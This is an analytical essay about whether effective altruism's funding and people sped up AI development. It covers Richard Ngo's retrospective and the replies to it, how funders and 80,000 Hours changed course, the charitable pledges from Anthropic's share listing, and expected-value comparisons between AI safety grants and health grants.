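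Dustin Moskovitz, who paid for the grant, doubts that it sped up AI at all. Paul Christiano has stood by his work on RLHF, which he defended at length in early 2023. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo gives Christiano some credit for explaining himself in public but finds the explanation defensive, and points out that its original version didn't even mention ChatGPT.

Some people think events have proved Christiano and Dario Amodei right. One LessWrong reader wrote in response to Ngo that their worldview had been "resoundingly vindicated". The two had expected powerful AI to come from scaling up familiar methods, without any deep new theory of intelligence. Ngo agrees about the forecast, and also thinks Christiano was right that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. But he complains that people treated Christiano's successful predictions as evidence for OpenAI's strategy.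 This is a fair distinction, since someone can correctly predict how AI will develop and still choose the wrong strategy.

### Mixed verdicts

Geoffrey Irving wrote that he moved from DeepMind to Britain's AI Security Institute partly because he was uncomfortable that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing that work anyway were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Although Oliver Habryka estimates that the movement has had a large effect on AI timelines, he considers it plausible but not obvious that it has done a great deal of net harm.

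After the 2023 crisis, Jaan Tallinn said that voluntary governance schemes are fragile. If a company's own safeguards can't be trusted, an investor who cares about safety has less reason to expect good results from choosing a company with admirable founders. Tallinn's comment still doesn't settle whether he should have invested in AI companies.

Sam Marks of Anthropic defends the alignment work there but is sceptical of other reasons for joining an AI company. In his exchange with Ngo in the comments on *What just happened?*, Marks wrote that people who want to improve the world are very unlikely to do best by accelerating their favourite developer. He also thinks safety-minded employees add little useful political pressure inside a company, and that their influence will shrink as AI does more of the research. He suggested places to work that he considers substantially better, including METR,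 the British and American government institutes, and safety teams at the companies.

### Yudkowsky's regrets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards OpenAI's launch as a disaster, also called it a "huge, huge mistake" not to spend more on alignment when the field was "small and weird and unproven". He thought no amount of later money could repair the damage. He didn't say whose mistake it was, and his own institute would have been an obvious recipient of early funding.

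### Ngo's retrospective

Ngo's series of posts, which he began publishing in August 2026, is the most thorough attempt by an insider to explain what went wrong. The first part covers the movement's ideas, its funders and its attraction to powerful people. The second is his history of research at the three companies.

Ngo says the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities and mostly did the reverse. Some of the people responsible gained a lot of power in the process. He argues that nobody should trust a community with more power if it can't notice this kind of failure.

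He blames a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and so do a great deal to bring it about sooner. His main example is Altman's 2015 email proposing a new laboratory to Musk. One reader objected that Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power and wasn't making an honest mistake. That may be true of Altman, but it wouldn't explain why so many less ambitious people accepted the same argument.

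Ngo also applies the idea to Open Philanthropy's grant. The $30 million looked marginal at 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but it turned out to be more than 20% of what donors actually gave. Ngo answers the defence that OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere by arguing that two groups who each help to do something bad are both responsible, even if it would have happened without either one.

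He also thinks Karnofsky paid too much attention to prestige. Karnofsky first heard the arguments about AI risk from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007, but discounted them for years, partly because MIRI had few impressive endorsements. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* won over some prominent people, he changed his mind and began to fund AI safety. Yet most of the money still went to prestigious places:

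| Recipient of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding | Sum in 2017 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million |
| University-affiliated groups | Almost $10 million |
| MIRI | $3.75 million |

MIRI, which recognized the importance of AI before almost anyone else, got less than a tenth of the total. Daniel Dewey, who worked on these grants, said one reason was that MIRI's research had little support among AI researchers. Ngo replies that most of those researchers didn't yet take the danger seriously, so their opinion was a poor guide.

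This is one of the weaker parts of Ngo's case. The LessWrong writer Wei Dai pointed out that MIRI had its own plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more funding in 2016 would have supported that attempt. When Ngo asked for evidence, Dai cited MIRI's stated plans from around 2013, which he couldn't remember it retracting, and what a former employee had told him. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan would at least have failed gracefully, because the first step was to develop a mathematical theory of agents, and nothing dangerous would follow without it. He is probably right that unfinished mathematics does less harm than GPT-3, but MIRI's early recognition of the danger doesn't prove that it knew how to prevent it.

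### Four current strategies he warns against

Ngo thinks the field is making similar mistakes now. He names four:

1. **Urging the US government to take AGI much more seriously.** The warnings of the 2010s drew in ambitious founders, and he fears that new ones will draw in ambitious politicians. He can easily imagine a law sold as a pause that lets only the president's favourite company continue, or hands AI development to the military.
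2. **Doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research.** He is most worried about building AI systems to automate alignment research, because a system that is good at this would also be good at making AI more powerful.
3. **Trusting Anthropic too much.** He compares this with the trust that people once placed in OpenAI.
4. **Thinking less clearly about politics in order to fit in.** He believes the field did the same with mainstream AI researchers, softening its ideas about AGI to win their respect. He says it now typically rules out half of the political spectrum without admitting it.

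The third warning has the most evidence. Moskovitz and Gwern both came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, but it later did. Ngo complained in August that no employee had publicly resigned over this change. Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left within weeks, and at least Benton attributed his departure to the pressure to compete.

The first warning is harder to accept. StanislavKrym, who replied to Ngo, shares some of his concerns about automated research and political conformity, but thinks government is one of the few ways to restrain a company like xAI. Researchers can refuse to work there, but xAI will find others. Ngo's worry about badly written laws is a good reason to be careful about what to ask for, as Anthropic's own draft bill showed, but a weaker reason to ask for no laws at all.

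Marks defends a version of the strategy described in the second warning. He imagines each generation of AI being safe and useful enough to help people make the next one safe. Any improvement in today's models would then matter because it would help with the next generation. Ngo replied that the companies cannot reliably tell how close they are to losing control, so they could go on believing that the plan was working until it failed.

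Ngo recommends that people avoid such mistakes by choosing as though they were deciding for many others like them. He compares someone who speeds up AI now to make it safe later with an investor who recognises a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. He also wants people to state in advance which beliefs their plans depend on and say publicly when those beliefs change. If Amodei had done this with his intention not to push the frontier, employees and supporters could have held him to it.

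### The best replies to Ngo

A LessWrong commenter argued that AI was much easier to improve than to align, especially when it was weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, the poor ratio of alignment to capabilities progress may not be anyone's fault, because no available strategy would have produced a much better one.

This reply could explain why alignment research achieved so little, but it doesn't explain why safety researchers worked on scaling. Anyone who knows that the dangerous part of a project is also the easy part has a good reason to leave that part alone. The reply is a better defence of people who wrote about the risk, founded MIRI or studied alignment theory than of people who trained GPT-3.

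Ngo says that safety researchers "pessimized" their goal, meaning that they pushed towards its opposite. One critic objected that the right comparison is with a world where they had done nothing, and that alignment is probably better for a given level of AI capability than it would be in that world. The critic argued that saying they pessimized alignment because they could have done even more for it is like saying that effective altruism harmed animals because some of its members worked on AI instead. Another participant agreed about the community as a whole but thought the charge might still fit particular projects, such as founding Anthropic, if those projects drew people away from safety work. The participant added that founding Anthropic was now a bet on the good it would do in the future, which is quite different from the original promise.

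Ngo's advice to choose on behalf of many people can also support joining the AI companies. If everyone who worried about AI had refused to join, less worried people would have built it, and their companies might have campaigned against every attempt at regulation. His advice therefore doesn't settle whether the extra care was worth the lost time.

Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, raised a more practical problem. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, and chose not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for its restraint and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A group that had published the ideas might have grown and become famous. If this is typical, people who avoid speeding up AI will gradually lose influence to people who don't, even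 if Ngo's advice is good.

### What ordinary members think

The movement's leaders don't speak for everyone. In 2025, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the AI safety community had split into two camps. One wants to race to superintelligence safely, arguing that it is coming anyway, and the other doesn't want anyone to race. An EA Forum user who shared his post concluded with dismay that most of effective altruism was in the first camp, and had stopped identifying as an effective altruist because of it.

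Another user replied with the results of a small poll on the Forum. It had 39 votes, and the percentages work out as follows:

| Preferred policy | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 10 | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 8 | 21% |
| Other regulation | 12 | 31% |
| Neutral | 2 | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US laboratory | 2 | 5% |

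The median voter wanted a pause under certain conditions, and hardly anyone wanted to go faster. But only 39 people voted. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share in favour of some kind of ban or pause could easily have been anywhere from 44% to 74%. They instead chose to take part, and people who had already left the movement over AI were presumably less likely to do so, which would make the poll understate opposition to the companies.

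The user who had shared Tegmark's post objected that no large donors had voted, nor had anyone from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours. The criticism is fair if the poll is used as a guide to where the money goes. It also suggests that many active members may disagree with the people who made the decisions.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Almost everyone with direct knowledge has something to lose.

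| Witness | Verdict | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The grant was neither among the better nor the worse ones (2023) | Oversaw the grant, is married to an Anthropic co-founder and now works there |
| Moskovitz | The grant probably didn't speed up AI | Paid for the grant and invested in Anthropic |
| Tallinn | Voluntary governance is fragile (2023) | Invested in DeepMind and Anthropic |
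| Christiano | His RLHF work was worthwhile (2023) | Helped invent RLHF and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026 |
| Yudkowsky | OpenAI's launch was a disaster (2021 and 2023) | Founded MIRI, which received far less money than OpenAI |
| Ngo | The field did the reverse of what it planned (2026) | Earned money and prestige at OpenAI and now does the kind of research he recommends |

Karnofsky's position is the most awkward. When he said in 2023 that OpenAI was not clearly a negative force, his wife was helping to run its rival Anthropic, so he had no simple reason to flatter OpenAI. But if funding a safety-minded AI company had been a terrible idea, that would have reflected badly on Anthropic too.

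Christiano's new role also creates conflicts. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it said he would recuse himself in connection with his work as a senior technical adviser. In the discussion of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Ngo wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He urged people to distance themselves from Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups, because he thought Christiano's worldview still shaped its strategy. Another commenter doubted that Christiano still had so much influence, since he had largely stopped taking part in these debates when he joined the US government.

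Pressure at work can also keep people quiet. Tegmark reported that an employee of a top AI company wanted to sign a 2025 statement against racing to superintelligence but feared the effect on his career. In a comment under *What just happened?*, a person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that changing this took months of internal argument. Marks, himself an Anthropic employee, warned that people at AI companies may overstate how much good their employers do, and advised anyone considering a job at one to consult thoughtful outsiders.

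The critics have incentives too. Ngo admits that his current research makes him look like he is "talking [his] book", and that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him. One reader told him that his contrarian posts had won him plenty of status. Habryka said that in his own circle, having worked at an AI company badly damages a person's reputation. People in that circle may lose standing for defending the companies, as people at Anthropic may for attacking them.

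Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve the most weight. Examples are Irving's unease about his old job, Marks's warning about his colleagues and Karnofsky's concession that OpenAI left less time to prepare. Ngo's admission that he once voted down criticism of OpenAI because he feared offending it is another, although it probably helped him with his current readers. Leo Gao, who had argued against some of the same projects while he worked at OpenAI, read Ngo's history and mainly concluded that his own objections had been right.

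## How funders changed course

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made no grants to OpenAI after the one it announced in 2017. It doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it regrets that grant, but its later spending gives some idea of what it learned. It now spends far more on AI, and the large AI grants it describes all go to organisations other than the companies building the leading models.

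### Coefficient Giving's AI grants

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and capacity-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which gives no comparable total for 2023. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

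Other counts for 2025 are higher because they use different categories. The EA Forum's *AI safety funder bulletin* counts about $400 million in public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Jacob Davis's Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts the organization's grants for "long-term and existential risk" at nearly $490 million.

Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who previously helped start DeepMind's work on large language models. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a 2025 grant of $28.7 million over three years to a nonprofit that does technical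 safety research. That grant is close in size and length to the one OpenAI received in 2017, but FAR.AI, unlike OpenAI, doesn't sell a leading AI model.

Coefficient Giving has also changed its mind about where safety researchers should work. In 2017 it hoped that OpenAI and DeepMind would be good places for them. It now thinks many people, "especially among staff currently working at frontier AI companies", could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to fund them.

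None of this is a policy against accelerating AI. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. It doesn't mention the danger of speeding up AI, even though it encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. Its grantmakers may well consider the danger in private, but outsiders can't check.

Funders also have less time to consider whether a grant could accelerate AI. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Quick decisions make it easier to miss how a project could backfire. But Open Philanthropy also left acceleration out of the long, careful reasons it published for the OpenAI grant.

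Capacity-building could still help staff AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites MATS, a programme that trains researchers in cohorts of around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but that figure doesn't separate those at nonprofits from those at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, comes closer to what the critics want. It made 89 AI safety grants worth $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20–40 million in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Tallinn's priorities, which include speed limits on AI development, certificates for data centres, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Speed limits are about as direct a response to acceleration as a funder could support. But these are priorities for what to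 fund, and the bulletin mentions no rule against funding research that might make AI more capable.

The bulletin mentions no such rule at the Long-Term Future Fund either. The fund makes small grants, usually $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. The bulletin puts the fund's giving at about $3 million, less than before. The fund is in transition and hasn't published a report on its grants for a long time, so there is little recent evidence of how it treats risky proposals.

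### What 80,000 Hours tells job-seekers

80,000 Hours changed its guidance more openly. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as a benefit, and warned of substantial harm "in some cases". It revised the article in May 2024, after the OpenAI board crisis, because it had become more concerned about the companies, according to the EA Forum version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*

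80,000 Hours' current version of the article, whose lead author is Arden Koehler, no longer lists governance among the benefits. It says "some roles" have a high potential for impact, where the earlier version said "many roles", and its warning about harm no longer includes the words "in some cases". It also says that the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, including many outside research and engineering, but it still calls such a job an important option to consider.

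The 80,000 Hours job board drew more anger. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a complaint to the organisation that some of the AI company jobs on the board looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that applicants got no warning about OpenAI's past behaviour. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours replied that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers.

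That position didn't last long. In July 2024, Raemon's *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* asked the board to drop OpenAI altogether and, less firmly, suggested dropping Anthropic too. By then the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The board's manager wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing a catastrophe, but thought that good people in those jobs would still help. He argued that even a reckless company should keep rivals from stealing its models.

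Raemon asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI relabelled ordinary product work as "alignment". The manager said he would drop a team if it failed to publish relevant safety research within about a year, or if it adopted a new stated goal with less emphasis on safety. These tests are useful, but a team could pass both while doing research that mostly improves the product, as RLHF research did. Another critic doubted that the listings were useful at all, arguing that someone who needs a job board to discover OpenAI is unlikely to make much difference to its safety.

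In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, the most shown for any employer, and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All were marked as safety, policy and security roles only. In response to criticism, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its list and made its disclaimers clearer, but it still lists jobs at all three companies.

80,000 Hours also narrowed its focus in July 2026, when it stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), its job board manager says he thinks AI may transform society within five years and that this calls for "all hands on deck". He considers several objections, including that other causes are easier to make progress on and that he might lose part of his audience, but he doesn't discuss whether sending more people into AI could speed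 up its development.

### How much the criticism had to do with it

| Activity | Before 2023 | 2023 to 2026 | Likeliest reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support for AI companies | $30 million to OpenAI | No further grants to OpenAI | OpenAI could raise money from investors |
| Board seats | Karnofsky's seat came with the OpenAI grant | No known seat in return for a grant, though Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board | The grants to OpenAI had ended |
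| Equity | Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried bought Anthropic shares | Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs to a nonprofit, and administrators sold Bankman-Fried's | Concern about personal profit, and FTX's bankruptcy |
| Outside technical research | In 2017, $3.75 million for MIRI and almost $10 million for university groups | $160 million for Resolution, over $70 million for Redwood, $28.7 million for FAR.AI | Fear that powerful AI is close, and hope of more donors |
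| Policy work | $55 million in 2019 to start a Georgetown University centre on technology and security | $11.5 million for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a new head of AI policy in Washington | The same fear, and more political interest |
| Advocacy for a pause | Little or nothing from the large funders | Tallinn supports speed limits, but Coefficient Giving's update names no pause campaign | Alarm at fast progress, and perhaps the criticism |

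The job board is the only case in which a critic's complaint clearly led to a change. Its manager thanked the critics and rewrote his disclaimers while the argument was going on. Even there, OpenAI's own conduct was the main cause. He had already tightened the listings after a run of news stories about the company, and he worried more about its honesty and its neglect of safety than about its effect on when powerful AI would arrive.

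Coefficient Giving says it grew because it now expects advanced AI sooner, citing signs such as the rise of AI agents that write code and AI companies' rapidly growing revenue. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them, because hiring takes time. It would probably have expanded for these reasons even if nobody had criticised the OpenAI grant.

FTX's collapse seems to have changed the movement's habits more than its view of AI companies. Many effective altruists stopped using the name, and charities became wary of relying on one rich donor. The movement also lost its biggest early stake in Anthropic because of the collapse, not because anyone had decided to sell it on principle.

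Politics can't explain much of what funders did before the autumn of 2026, because the Trump administration's public campaign against effective altruism began only that September. The campaign also pushes the other way, towards faster AI. Public opinion may help to explain the interest in policy. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* shows that Open Philanthropy was already funding policy work in 2024 and 2025, including research on how governments could control computing power.

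The funders' harshest opponents on the right think the change has gone much further. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists used political committees, charities and research groups in a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. If this were true, it would be a very thorough response to the charge that they accelerated AI's risks. People who campaign for a pause disagree with this account. One of them announced a break with the movement in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, complaining of people on "the AI industry's money and glory payroll". A reader who had given $30,000 to the campaign group PauseAI objected to being dismissed along with the rest of the movement.

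### The money from Anthropic's listing

The amounts that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised to charity are much larger than anything the movement has handled before. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, breaks them down using the company's share prospectus and estimates by TechCrunch. At the listing price of $83 a share, they come to roughly this:

| Source | Value at $83 | Terms |
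|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 5% of the company's shares, with no timetable for giving them away |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for newer staff |
| Seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | 80% of their equity, not legally binding |

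That makes about $248 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Anthropic says the fund and the earlier pledges commit roughly 20% of its shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

The promised total is uncertain. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $87.64 two trading days later. The prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities. The total could also grow, because Anthropic's board may give the Public Benefit Fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its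 value. The first such rise would come at about $124.50 a share.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The generous match is one reason, and the company's hiring may be another. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) cites a former employee whose interviewer asked if he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, without being sure whether the job depended on it, and left before he received any shares.

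### Where the donations may go

The founders haven't settled on recipients, and the Public Benefit Fund isn't necessarily for AI safety. Anthropic's separate gifts so far include $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will also give to a government savings scheme for children.

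Employees' money seems more likely to reach the movement's causes. Shultz cites reports that some employees plan to support EA-oriented organisations. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is already arranging a supply of cheap mobile phones to reach more households.

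Many of the new donors will want advice, which could give a few grantmakers enormous influence. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, as likely gatekeepers. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* counts $1.25 billion in grants from six EA-aligned organisations in 2025. If a tenth of the promised shares went through those organisations, they would have about 20 times that amount to give away.

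### Dependence on the industry

Williams (2026) gives the critics' old complaint a new form in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has grown too close to the companies, and too open to handing the future to AI, to lead the opposition. Someone whose charity budget rises with Anthropic's share price has a reason to oppose anything that would lower it, including a pause in AI development.

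The size of that incentive can be estimated from the promised shares. They number about three billion, so each $1 drop in the share price lowers their total value by about $3 billion. If a strict law cut the price by a tenth, charities would lose about $25 billion on paper, or 25 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

Most existing funders also have some link to the companies:

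| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its main donors were early investors in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic's first two rounds under an earlier name |
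| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt invested in the same round |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied some of its first money |

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these sums and warns that some overlap. Including two small funders, the expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. Roughly 80% of that comes from funders whose main backers have owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic.

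That percentage overstates the dependence so far. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn made money from Skype, so both could keep giving if Anthropic failed, while an Anthropic engineer whose only wealth is Anthropic stock could not. The objection is therefore much stronger for the donations expected from 2027 onwards than for the grants of the past decade.

Davis complains more broadly in Jacobin that the movement mostly pays for its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships, and that much of the research it funds, such as interpretability and RLHF, makes AI more capable. He points out that Coefficient Giving spent only about $150 million on global health and development in 2025. He also argues that AI safety can hardly be a neglected problem when Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion.

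The last point confuses a company's value with spending on safety, since investors are mostly paying for Anthropic's future sales. His figures for global health are also out of date. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the funder announced a gift to GiveWell on 23 July 2026 that is about as large as the funder's planned spending on AI safety for the year. His point about safety research that also makes AI more capable is stronger, because Coefficient Giving has published no test for telling when a project would do that.

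A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. This removes one financial motive, but the nonprofit, which they haven't named, will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said at a public discussion in July that there was plenty of room for other funders and that he didn't expect his own organisation to be "overwhelmingly dominant". More funders would make it harder for one organisation to silence critics, but they wouldn't help much if they all held the same stock.

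Tallinn is the best example of an investor who will oppose the interests of a company he has invested in. He supports speed limits and vetoes that could badly hurt Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That money may do some good, but a group that relies on it would struggle to campaign for rules that Anthropic opposes.

The Public Benefit Fund has the weakest protection so far. Anthropic wholly owns the company that holds the fund's shares, and it has promised to say more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

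## What the record implies for putting more money into AI

Nobody can undo the grant to OpenAI or the publication of the scaling laws, but donors still have to decide where to put new money. Within effective altruism, the main choices are AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

### The argument from track record

Some of the movement's biggest AI projects may have done more harm than good. A donor who believes this should consider new AI projects more likely to backfire than they once seemed, and so expect less good from them. Malaria nets work as well as before, so they look better by comparison.

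A sceptic on the EA Forum made a milder version of this argument in 2026. The sceptic thought AI might have developed in much the same way without the movement, because companies had their own reasons to make models reliable and to study how they work. In that case, the money and effort would have done more good if spent on bed nets and getting hens out of cages. Another user thought the stronger criticism was that early safety efforts had made the AI race start sooner and go faster. If that is right, the donations did more harm than good.

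It is also easier to check whether health charities work. Nick Laing, who writes about global health from Uganda, observed in *NickLaing's Quick takes* that statisticians had criticised the Happier Lives Institute's research in detail, while AI organisations and funders seemed to get much less scrutiny. The institute looks for charities that make people happier. Laing wanted everyone else to get more scrutiny, without reducing it for global health. Someone replied that health organisations get more of it partly because they publish more data. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means donors are less likely to find out when an AI safety project has failed.

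To see how much one bad result should matter, suppose a donor thinks the movement's judgement about AI is equally likely to be good or poor. If it is good, 70% of its big projects help, and if it is poor, only 40% do. The donor therefore gives a new project a 55% chance of helping. Then the donor learns that a big past project did harm. Harm is twice as likely if the judgement is poor, so the chance that it is good falls from a half to a third, and the new project's chance of helping falls from 55% to 50%.

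The donor should change their mind by less than this, because nobody knows for certain that any of the big projects did net harm. The comparison also works only if the new project resembles the old ones. The best evidence of acceleration is the work of the people who scaled up GPT-3 and then started a rival company. A grant to test models for dangerous abilities has little in common with that, so the record is only a weak reason not to fund another METR, though it is a strong reason not to fund another OpenAI.

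### Replies in favour of more AI funding

Donors can't undo any acceleration that effective altruism has already caused, but they can still learn from investments that went badly. Giving to malaria charities won't make AI arrive later, and if the movement did bring it forward, safety work may be more urgent as a result.

A better reply is that the movement's money is now too small to speed up AI much. In 2017, one grant could cover about a third of OpenAI's costs. In 2026, AI safety funders together expect to give about $1.8 billion, while Anthropic alone has committed about $800 billion to computing power. Yet $1.8 billion is probably a large share of what the world spends on AI safety, so it can still do a lot of good. The weakness of this reply is that a small budget can still produce an idea that speeds up AI. The first RLHF experiments needed very little human labour, and a safety group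 that published something equally useful today could speed up every company at once.

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky makes a similar point about people. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would prefer slower progress but thinks slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

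Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic give him strong reasons to think so. He also predicted that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, but in September 2026 Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's call for everyone to slow down. Even so, he is probably right that a few careful people have less effect on the speed of AI now than in 2019, when OpenAI was small and few others were scaling language models.

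The remaining reply is that AI risk is near, so work on it is worth more. One Forum user pointed out that malaria nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. Companies' promises to stop using eggs from caged hens are worth almost nothing if humanity ends before the companies keep them. Someone answered that nets last only three years anyway, but most of their value comes from the decades a child they save goes on to live.

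The chance that everyone will die soon is a weaker reason to fund AI work over health than it seems. If that chance is 20%, a health grant loses at most about a fifth of its value. A nearer danger also makes any further acceleration of AI more harmful.

Health aid could also become pointless if AI quickly ended poverty and disease, but *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* gives some reasons to doubt that it will. In a South African screening study, a model for detecting tuberculosis flagged only about 25% of abnormal X-rays. When researchers in Uganda tested a skin-disease app on dark skin, the right diagnosis was among its top five guesses only 17% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but they will still need data about patients and diseases that rarely appear in training data, and children will need bed nets in the meantime.

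### When an AI grant beats a health grant

Suppose a proven health grant of $1 million is worth 1 unit. At $5,500 per life, it saves about 180 children. An AI grant of the same size does 10 units of good if it helps and 10 units of harm if it backfires. If p is the chance that it helps, its expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 1 only if p is above 0.55. If backfiring does just 5 units of harm, the expected value is 15p − 5, and the AI grant wins when p is above 0.40. With a benefit of B and a harm of H, it wins when

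p > (1 + H) / (B + H)

All these figures are illustrative, but the formula shows what matters:

| Benefit if the AI grant helps | Harm if it backfires | Chance of helping needed to beat the health grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 10 | 55% |
| 10 | 20 | 70% |
| 250 | 250 | 50.2% |

For comparison, Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", and says new arguments could easily change his mind. He also quotes Karnofsky, who calls AI safety a great cause but thinks the odds of one's work in it doing good are "worse than 51/49". With 10 units at stake either way, a 60% chance makes the AI grant worth 2 units, twice as much as the health grant, while a 51% chance makes it worth 0.2. Neither estimate is for a particular new grant, and a careful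 donor should be able to find grants with better odds than average.

The result also depends on how much is at stake. Ten units is about 1,800 lives, which equals cutting the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 4.5 million, counting only people alive today. If all the AI safety giving expected in 2026 did equally well, it would cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points. Someone who thinks this money could move the risk by a whole percentage point, up or down, should assume 250 units are at stake instead of 10. The AI grant is then worth five health grants if it has a 51% chance of helping, but if the chance is 49%, its expected harm equals the benefit of five health grants.

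Longtermists, who also count future generations, would use far larger numbers. Their decision would depend almost entirely on whether p is above or below a half, and hardly at all on the value of the health grant. The track record therefore matters more to them, even though they are usually the most eager to fund AI work.

Many grants probably change nothing. If 80% have no effect, then with 10 units at stake, the rest must help 75% of the time for AI grants to beat the health grant on average. The chance of an early catastrophe matters much less, because reducing the health grant's value by a fifth lowers the break-even point only from 55% to 54%.

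### Not knowing whether a grant helps or harms

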